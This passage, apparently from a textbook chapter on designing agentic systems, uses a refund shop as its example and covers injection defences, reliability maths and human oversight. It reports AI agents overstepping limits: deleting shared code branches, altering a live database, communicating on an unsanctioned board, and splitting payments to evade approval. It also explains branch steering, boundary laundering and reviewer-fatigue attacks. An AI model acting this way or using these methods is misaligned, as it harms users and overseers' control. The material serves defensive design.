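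The refund system already has such a policy. It sends money only to the original payment method, which code reads from the shop's records, so a request to send it to a new account has no effect.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel services, and hostile text meant to divert the agent. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's original tests showed much better security than simpler defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

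Later tests found similar security but a different effect on ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, on the full benchmark, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59 but failed to stop a few attacks. CaMeL's score of 29 may be too low, because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in their own defence doing better.

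Much of the drop in completed tasks seems to come from the checks on data rather than from the fixed plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. A better design can apparently avoid some of this loss. The same researchers built their own agent in a small programming language where every value carries a label. With its checks always on, this agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

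Planning ahead is harder when an agent works through a screen, because it can't know what will appear. Foerster and colleagues had a model write complete plans for such tasks, with fallbacks for problems such as cookie banners and failed clicks. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that can look at the screen before each action.

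### Steering a plan through its own branches

A plan with 40 branches also gives an attacker 40 places to influence it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker alters what the quarantined model sees so that the program takes a harmful path already in the plan, without adding any new action. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner might lead the agent to click through to a malicious site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the effect of a click depends on what is at those coordinates, whereas "send email" always does the same thing.

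*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes one defense, COBRA, which checks every web request and tool call against limits that the planner sets for each branch before the agent sees the screen. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four benchmarks, a large improvement, but 23 attacks still got through.

The refund system also branches, on whether the customer is eligible. If a model decided eligibility after reading the customer's message, the customer could write a message that steered it towards "refund". The fixed sequence would then calculate the amount and pay it, with every component working as designed. The shop's rules avoid this as long as they rely on records that the customer can't write to, such as the courier's record of the delivery date.

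### What a proof can establish

Benchmarks measure how well a defence performs against known attacks. Dongol instead examined which defences hold no matter what a deceived model does, and checked the answers with Isabelle, software that verifies each step of a proof.

Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys hostile text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing about the user's data that an attacker couldn't have learned by sending the reference agent some message. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains only the calendar doesn't violate this standard, because the attacker could have got it by asking for a meeting. An injection that also obtains a password reset code, which the assistant would never normally send, does violate it.

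Dongol applied this standard to 25 small example agents. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Does an injection leak data? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Yes, unless the model respects the marks | Security depends on the model |
| Remove the tools an injection could use at the first untrusted read | No, whatever the plan | The agent can't send a reply afterwards |
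| Allow one outgoing message per run | Yes, if the agent reads hostile text before sending its own message | The injection can use up the message |
| Have a person approve the use of a tool | Yes | The injection can use up the approval |
| Have a person approve the exact message | Not through its contents, though its timing may reveal something | Takes a person's time |
| Label private data and refuse to send it | Depends on the plan | May block the honest reply as well |

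The result for labels matters most for CaMeL. In one example, a quarantined model reads a stranger's email together with the user's private notes and drafts a reply. The interpreter labels the draft private because it depends on the notes, and blocks it from being sent. This prevents leaks however the quarantined model behaves, but it also stops the agent from ever sending an honest reply.

In another example, the plan uses the quarantined model's answer only to choose between two fixed messages. Neither message contains private data, so both pass the label check. But hostile text can make the choice depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about them from which message arrives. Labeling only the data therefore doesn't protect every plan. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels a value with the conditions that led to it. That mode should prevent this leak, but Dongol didn't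 model it.

Labels can also fail when the software tracking them has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some values that depend on a private condition, and that automatic retries outside the interpreter can gradually reveal information. Their language avoids this by tracking every value throughout the program, and they proved its guarantee with the Lean proof checker.

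Removing the tools at the first untrusted read is the most general of the successful defences, and it closely matches Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle. The proof assumes that each injection triggers one action at a time, and that private data doesn't affect when the model follows an injection. It also covers only leaks. A hostile message that gets the shop to pay a false refund without revealing anything doesn't count as a failure under Dongol's standard, so the shop needs separate protection for payments.

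### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which one agent gives work to others, and found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

In one example, a user asks for a Slack message to be sent to a colleague summarising job applicants. A coordinating agent gets the records from a database agent, summarises them, and has a notification agent send the summary. The database contains a hostile instruction. The first two agents treat the records as untrusted data and keep to their plans. But the coordinating agent puts the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then plans an extra step and emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

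Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They also proved that if agents can freely pass results to each other and at least one tool returns untrusted text, some request will let that text shape another agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and a set of named values, which that agent's program can use but its planner never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool, and each value keeps its labels when it is passed between agents. The coordinating agent can still send the instruction "send the attached text to the attached person", but the text can't change the notification agent's plan.

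To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results show only the effect of protecting the plans.

| Model | Attacks that succeed with no CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
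| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is small, but it matches the explanation, and attackers who knew of the weakness could target it.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on a model's own resistance instead of such designs, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and people who adapted their attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks as well.

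CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL reduce task completion less as models improve. In a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 additional point for those two models.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent's program had no step to check for this substitution, so it continued. The separation prevents hostile text from redirecting an agent, but it also prevents the planner from detecting ordinary problems.

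Multi-CaMeL covers only systems in which each agent receives instructions from a single agent above it. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that share memory or communicate as peers.

### Separating exposure from power

The main consequence for a designer is that no agentic component should have both exposure to untrusted text and the power to act. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent leaks information when it can both read an inbox and fetch web pages, but not when it can do only one of these.

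Limits on what an agent can do have to be enforced outside the model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent running on seL4, a small operating system kernel that controlled which functions the agent could call. Fewer AgentDojo attacks succeeded when the agent could call only the functions its task needed. The model saw the same list of functions either way, so the improvement came from enforcing the limit. Such a limit still doesn't stop an attack that needs only the functions the task already uses.

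The refund system in the previous assignment mostly follows the rule. The evidence agent is exposed because it reads the customer's complaint, but it can only read that customer's records. The payment component can move money, but it follows rules and never receives the message. The reply component reads the complaint and sends email, so it is both exposed and able to act. However, its model only writes an explanation, and code sets the recipient and the sum. A hostile message could make the shop send that customer something embarrassing, but it couldn't make the shop send anyone else's data.

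Looking something up can also send information out. If the evidence agent could enter any text into a search on an outside website, a hostile message could make it include the customer's records in the search. Its tracking tool should therefore accept only the tracking number that the shop has stored for the order.

A hostile message might also cause the evidence agent to leave an earlier refund out of the case file, and the eligibility rules would then approve another. The agent cannot issue payments, but its output can lead to one. This is a simple form of boundary laundering, because the rules treat the agent's account as if it were the shop's own record. The eligibility component should look up the delivery date and earlier refunds itself. It can use the agent's findings to locate unusual records, after checking that they belong to the same order. A clerk who receives a case should see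 the original records as well as the agent's summary.

The shop has always had to deal with customers who lie, and these measures don't stop someone from lying about a smell. But they would keep a customer who hides instructions in the complaint from gaining much more than one who lies.

### A task that needs both

Some tasks can't be divided so neatly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant to answer a message by finding the information the sender wants in the user's recent emails. The assistant has to read a stranger's message, search private emails and send the stranger a reply.

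A fixed plan of one search, one draft and one reply to the sender helps only a little. The sender may be the attacker, and the message can still influence what the assistant searches for and what it puts in the reply. Having a quarantined model write the draft doesn't solve this, because that model needs both the sender's request and the private emails. If the interpreter blocks any message based on private emails, it also blocks every useful reply.

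The user could instead approve each reply. According to Dongol's results, the approval must apply to the exact text and recipient, because an injection could use up a general permission to send an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so code should remove those characters before the user sees the draft. Checking a reply is also much harder for someone using the assistant by voice.

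Approval takes time and becomes less reliable when people have to give it often. Before the assistant reads the stranger's message, the user can reduce the possible damage by choosing which emails the assistant may search. If she picks one project's folder, a hostile message can expose only what is in that folder, even if she approves a bad reply.

Narrower versions of the task may not need approval. If strangers only ask when she is free, a quarantined model can extract the dates from the message, and code can look up the calendar and fill in a standard reply. The attacker can then learn when she is free on the dates they ask about, which she has already agreed to tell anyone. For open-ended requests, no design described here lets an agent read the message, search all her emails and send the reply on its own without risking a leak.

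## How failures in separate components combine

If the reading component of the refund system extracts the wrong order number, the other five components can work correctly and still refund the wrong item. Permissions limit what a component can do directly, but not what happens once other components rely on its output. The argument for matching autonomy to risk assumes that a designer can confine a component's risk to that component, so it depends on how often errors spread and what stops them.

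A system can fail even when no single component has clearly failed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician then follows. The search may have found the best match and the model may have summarised it accurately, but nothing in the system checked whether the procedure still applied.

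### Sequence, parallel and loop

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, define a component's reliability as the probability that its output is acceptable. The definition covers both language models and ordinary software, so it works for systems that mix the two. If the components have reliabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, the reliability of the whole depends on how they are connected:

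| Arrangement | Reliability of the whole | With two components at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ | 96.0% |
| Parallel, both outputs needed | r₁ × r₂ | 96.0% |
| Parallel, either output enough | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 99.96% |
| Loop of K rounds, both right in every round | (r₁ × r₂)^K | 81.7% for five rounds |

Having two components do the same job helps only if there is a way to check their answers. If two agents search for a missing delivery record, one may find what the other missed, and code can confirm that the record belongs to the order. But if two agents disagree about whether a complaint justifies a refund, the shop still doesn't know which one is right.

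The loop formula applies when one bad round spoils the result. Many loops instead repeat until a check passes, such as a coding agent that keeps editing until its tests pass. This works like having several components do the same job. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and the check always recognises success, the chance of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

All these formulas assume that components fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. For components in a sequence, this assumption usually leads the formula to underestimate reliability. Six components at 98% have a combined reliability of 88% if their failures never fall on the same request, and 98% if they always do. The formula gives 88.6%, close to the worst case. This estimate holds only if each component's 98% was measured on the inputs it actually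 receives, because a component tested on tidy examples may do worse with another model's output.

When either of two outputs is enough, assuming that components fail independently is optimistic. Two components that are each 98% reliable reach 99.96% together if they fail independently, but only 98% if they always fail on the same requests. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes a way to bound a system's reliability without assuming independence.

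### The refund system from end to end

Suppose agents run all six components of the refund system, and each produces an acceptable output 98% of the time. For simplicity, this single rate replaces the separate error rates used earlier. An approved refund needs all six components to succeed, so the system gets 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, of approved refunds right. A refusal skips the calculation and payment, so it needs only four components to succeed, and the system gets 92.2% of refusals right.

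The shop's chosen design uses rules for eligibility, the amount and payment. If each of these components is 99.9% reliable and the other three stay at 98%, the whole system is 93.8% reliable (0.98³ × 0.999³). Almost all the remaining failures come from reading messages, gathering evidence and writing replies. Making the three rule-based components perfect would raise overall reliability only to 94.1%.

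The shop could add a check that finds and repairs 90% of the errors in those other three components. For example, code could compare the extracted order number with the customer's account, and look the number up again if they don't match. Each component's error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the system would get 99.1% of refunds right, assuming the check never makes a correct output wrong.

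A clumsy reply and a €6,000 overpayment each count as one failure in these percentages, so the percentages complement the expected losses calculated earlier but can't replace them.

Letting a model work for longer may also make it more reliable. Yang and Zhu represent this with the formula

r = (1 − e^(−αX))(1 − e^(−βL))

where *X* and *L* measure the length of the model's reasoning and of its answer, and α and β determine how quickly each one helps. Every extra word adds less than the one before. With a fixed budget for answers, the best split gives more to components that improve slowly. A rule-based component's reliability is fixed by how engineers built it. Yang and Zhu chose this curve for its shape and did not fit it to data, so it can't tell the shop how much a longer answer would gain.

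### Shared blind spots

The check would repair fewer than 90% of errors if it were a second call to the same language model, which would probably repeat its own mistakes, as with the kettle email. If it repaired only 50%, the system's reliability would fall from 99.1% to 96.7%, and failures would rise from about 90 to 326 per 10,000 approved refunds.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for how often an error gets past such a check:

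P(undetected error) = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here *p* is the probability that the component makes an error, *q* is the probability that the check would miss one, and φ is the correlation between the two events. For the refund system, *p* is 2% and *q* is 10%. If the two events are independent, φ is zero and 0.2% of outputs contain an undetected error. A correlation of 0.19 raises this to 1%, so the check catches only half the errors. The check catches none at 0.43, the highest correlation possible with these rates.

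Such correlations are common. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. Components can also lose their independence by influencing each other unexpectedly. For example, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board.

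Using a different model or different instructions for the check can reduce the correlation, but Banu notes that only measurement can show by how much. A check that uses another kind of information, such as the order numbers in the customer's account, is safer because it is less likely to fail together with the component it checks.

### Repairing an error or stopping the system

Checks that can detect a problem but can't fix it make the system safer without increasing the number of refunds completed. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 approved refunds under each arrangement.

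| Arrangement | Right | Stopped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents | 8,858 | 0 | 1,142 |
| Three rule-based components, no check | 9,384 | 0 | 616 |
| The same, with a check that repairs 90% of errors | 9,910 | 0 | 90 |
| The same, with a check that repairs 50% of errors | 9,674 | 0 | 326 |
| The same, with a check that stops on 90% of errors | 9,384 | 530 | 86 |

The check that only stops tasks when it finds errors leaves about as few wrong results as the check that repairs 90% of errors, but it also leaves 530 customers waiting. A benchmark that gave credit only for completed tasks would show no benefit from the stop-only check.

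A clerk would have to handle the stopped requests. At ten minutes each, this would cost €5 per request, or €2,650 in total. This is worthwhile for errors in the evidence, which can lead to a wrong €60 decision. An average bad reply costs about €5, so stopping replies would gain nothing overall, though it would still make sense for complaints about electrical products. The check may also stop requests that were fine. If it stopped 2% of the correct refunds, the clerk would have about 190 more requests to handle.

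### How an agent fails

Retrying helps only if an agent's failures vary from one attempt to the next. Rabanser and colleagues, whose safety score came up earlier, also measured how consistent, robust and predictable agents are. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times.

One of their measures is outcome consistency. For each task it is

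(2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can therefore need different treatment. One might always fail on the same tenth of requests. Retrying won't help, but the shop can identify those requests by testing and send them to a clerk. The other might fail one time in ten on every request. A second attempt would usually succeed, though the shop would still need a way to notice the first failure.

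None of the 15 models was very consistent, and they often failed tasks they had completed in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

The models handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well, but many were sensitive to changes in wording that didn't affect the meaning. This is a particular problem when one model writes another's input. If an update makes the reading component summarise complaints in a different style, the evidence agent could start to fail even though every summary is accurate.

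A system that hands uncertain cases to a person also depends on the agent's confidence. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help the person choose which answers to check. The agent also needs discrimination, the ability to give lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones.

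Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly overall, moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. The study's newest models date from mid-2026, so later ones may do better. In customer service, recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. This supports the shop's decision to calculate and pay refunds with code.

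### Adding more agents

Designers sometimes add agents so that the agents can divide up the work or check each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when this helps by comparing 260 configurations across nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements of agents. Each arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The benchmarks included financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft.

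| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
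| Hybrid | A coordinator, with some direct contact between the other agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. Kim and colleagues examined the record, or trace, of each run to estimate how much extra computation came from coordination failures between agents. Their task-level measure is closer to what most people would understand by error amplification:

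task-level amplification = share of tasks the group fails ÷ share a single agent fails

They put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised ones.

Trace-level amplification also did not predict performance after controlling for other factors, such as efficiency and coordination overhead. The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests that a checking stage intercepts errors before they spread, but it greatly overstates the effect on finished work. Making several attempts is not enough without a way to compare the answers or select the best one. The independent agents had no such step, and they did worse than a single agent.

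The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. Central coordination raised the score in financial analysis by 80.8%, because agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every group of agents scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. In one example, a coordinator assigned separate agents to look up a recipe and check the inventory, but only the agent that crafted the object was needed. The refund system is more like the Minecraft task, since most components need the previous one's output.

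More contact between agents also created new ways to fail. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in the centralised arrangement and 12.4% in the hybrid one. The most robust finding was that extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. A refund agent that is right 98% of the time is far above that threshold, so the shop would probably gain little by adding more agents.

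All the components in this study were language-model agents, including the coordinator that checked the others' work. The study therefore compares ways to organise agents and doesn't show what happens when rules replace one of them. A rule-based check might do better than the coordinator because it would be less likely to overlook the same errors as the agents, or worse because it couldn't judge a financial analysis.

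### Permitted steps that break a rule together

A system can also do harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. Suppose an agent in the refund shop can pay up to €500 without a clerk's approval. To complete a €900 refund, it could send two payments of €450. Both are within the limit, so the full refund would go through without the approval it was meant to need.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many of the violations organisations worry about are of this kind. One of their examples resembles the earlier leak of customer notes, except that a single agent reads a database and then sends an external email.

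In another of their examples, a financial institution must keep its advisory and trading departments apart. An agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. The reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the confidential details. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, so neither testing them separately nor rating the whole system by its riskiest agent would reveal the problem.

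Ordinary access control misses such cases because it checks only whether an agent may take a particular action. Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy function that a separate system evaluates before every action. Its inputs are the agent's identity, the steps taken so far, the proposed action, and relevant facts about the organisation, such as what other agents have done. Its output is the probability that the action would break a rule. Access control is a special case of this function that ignores the earlier steps.

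For the €900 refund, the function would count the first €450 when evaluating the second payment. The payment gate described earlier would do the same if it recorded past refunds on each order. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto unanticipated paths. A limit on single payments could do this by leading an agent to split a refund.

Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments. It also requires someone to anticipate the dangerous combinations. A rule based only on the order of steps can also block too much. For example, a rule that blocks every external email after a database search would block a note that contains nothing from the database. Labels that follow each piece of data, like those in CaMeL, are more precise because they record what went into the message.

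Dangerous combinations are easier to find when the sequence of steps is fixed, because there are fewer possible sequences to check. An agent that can choose any of five tools at each of ten steps has almost 10 million possible sequences. The code that connects the refund system's components allows only a few, so a designer can examine them all. The evidence agent still chooses its own steps, but only within the limits set on its tools.

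### Finding faults in the workflow graph

Software can also look for bad combinations before a system runs. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called APSIS, which turns a workflow's code into a graph of its steps, the connections between them and the data they share. The graph also records how each part behaves, such as which inputs a step requires and what happens when two steps write to the same place.

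APSIS then searches the graph for 12 kinds of fault. In one example, a research step passes its findings to an analysis step, which passes its results to a verification step. Verification always sends the work back to analysis, so the workflow never ends. Each step is fine on its own, and the developer's software accepts the workflow without a warning. In a real case of this kind, a single run that should have cost less than $50 cost $47,000 before anyone noticed.

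Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from 13 software frameworks for building such systems and identified 783 workflow bugs. About three quarters of the bugs could not be seen from the pattern of connections alone. For instance, two steps that run at the same time might both save a result under the same name. Whether one result erases the other depends on how the framework merges them, which a diagram of the connections doesn't show.

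In a test on 135 faulty workflows and the repaired version of each, APSIS found 84% of the faults and raised false alarms on 8% of the repaired versions. When restricted to the pattern of connections, it found only 50% of the faults. The frameworks' own checks found none. Three language models acting as judges found 77% to 88% but also reported faults in 49% to 67% of the repaired workflows.

The 84% applies only to faults that are visible in a workflow's design, because Chen and colleagues excluded all others from the test. APSIS could detect a route to the payment component that bypasses the eligibility rules, but not that the evidence agent has attached the wrong record. False alarms would also be more of a problem in ordinary use. In the test, half the workflows were faulty and 91% of the warnings were correct. If only one workflow in 20 had a fault, about 36% of the warnings would be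 correct at the same error rates. An analysis takes less than a second, so a developer may still find the warnings worth investigating.

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 open-source projects, and the projects' developers have fixed 33 of them. Several involved a safeguard that had no effect. One workflow had a limit on the number of steps in a loop, but no run could reach it. Another included a reviewer but returned the final revision without sending it to the reviewer.

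## Whether people can still steer and stop the system

Software such as APSIS can detect that a reviewer never receives an agent's work, but not whether a reviewer who does receive it would notice a mistake or could act in time. That depends on the four abilities that make up controllability: predicting what a component will do, stopping it, correcting it, and explaining afterwards what it did.

### Predicting, stopping, correcting and explaining

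| Ability | Rule-based component | Agentic component |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | The same input leads to the same steps, though a very large set of rules can defeat prediction | The steps vary between runs, but the agent's tools limit what can happen |
| Stop | Easy between steps, unless the component finishes before anyone can react | Possible at any action, though the agent may already have sent messages or started other agents |
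| Correct | An engineer edits the rule, which fixes every later case | A person can give new instructions, which the agent may misread, or take away a tool, which always works |
| Explain | Staff can trace the decision to a rule | A log shows what the agent did, but its stated reasons may not be the real ones |

Rule-based systems are usually easier to predict and explain, but even one with simple rules can be very hard to steer. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, discusses MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that depended on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing met the air. The designers believed MCAS couldn't fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. MCAS contained no learned model, but pilots who didn't know it existed could hardly predict or stop it.

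Shneiderman also mentions high-frequency trading programs, which have caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes. Nobody could intervene that quickly, but market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades.

An agent can be easy to steer if people can undo what it does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent may edit files inside a project without any check because developers keep earlier versions and can review the changes later. Developers can't predict which files the agent will edit, but they can restore the old versions.

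This works only for files with a saved version, and the same agent's mistakes are much harder to correct elsewhere. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another tried to alter a live database. The refund shop could make payments easier to correct by holding each transfer until the evening, whether a script or an agent started it.

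People need a way to change an action as well as reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's agent platform. In one, the user confirms or refuses a proposed action. In the other, the agent hands over control, and the user can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. A clerk with the second option could reduce a €60 refund to €40 without sending the case back.

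### Adding a person to a risky component

Regulators often treat human oversight as a safeguard in itself. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. The Act doesn't require human approval of every action, and it mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output.

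That danger is considerable when people approve agents' actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

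Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a language model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers had no projects of their own to protect. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic acknowledged then that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes. But the experiment suggests few people review that carefully.

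People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), though still not well. In the group asked to approve or reject actions as they came up, 34 participants each saw seven actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, and they approved 96 of these 238 actions (40.3%). Each person saw dangerous actions more often than in Anthropic's experiment, which may have made people more alert.

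Another group wrote permission rules in advance. In the initial sample, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved actions one by one (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points), though only 16 people in that sample wrote rules. The result is still a warning for designers who prefer rules, because rules that an ordinary user writes before the work starts may catch less overreach than the same user would catch during it.

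In the refund system, a clerk who caught 13.6% of the payment agent's errors would prevent €3,400 of the €25,000 lost each year, but the checking would cost €5,000. A clerk might well spot a €6,000 refund for a kettle more easily than a tester spots a dangerous command. However, a fixed rule that compares each refund with the original payment would catch that error every time, at almost no cost.

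### Too many requests, and too little in them

Approval often fails because people stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

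In 31 reports, some of which may overlap with the 80, the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files, so even an attentive user could lack the information needed to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

Asking for fewer approvals can make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so it is safest to request approval for only some actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a filter flags 20, including eight of the dangerous ones. If a reviewer catches dangerous actions at the rate seen early in Anthropic's experiment, reviewing only the flagged actions stops 1.4 dangerous ones on average. Reviewing all 1,000 would stop about 0.6, because the catch rate falls after the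 first 50.

Even the testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands, so tiredness explains only part of the problem.

People seem to think harder about whole plans than about individual permission requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety, but a plan shows what a series of actions is for. Reviewing a plan would also let a clerk see two €450 payments together instead of approving each one separately.

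An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's automated check avoids being misled by the agent's explanations because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. A person who reads a persuasive explanation next to the "approve" button can still be misled by it.

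### Checking finished work

Some errors get past people who are trying to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success in finding defects varied considerably between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same, so it would have been almost no help in deciding which work to check again.

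A better display may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw the usual detailed list of steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

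*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal while judging each of the agent's steps and foreseeing its consequences, which makes oversight harder. They tend to accept suggestions even when these are wrong, and they are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own. In the refund shop, a clerk handling an unclear case should therefore read the original records and form a view before seeing any model's recommendation.

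Human review may still be useful. The clerk who decides the shop's unclear cases sees about three a day and spends ten minutes on each. This job is very different from approving hundreds of commands, and these experiments don't measure how well people do the clerk's job. They do show that a designer has to test the reviewer as well as the agent before counting the reviewer as a safeguard.

### Taking over when automation fails

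If a component's work still has to be done after it is stopped, people may have to take it over. Research on older forms of automation suggests that the more a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

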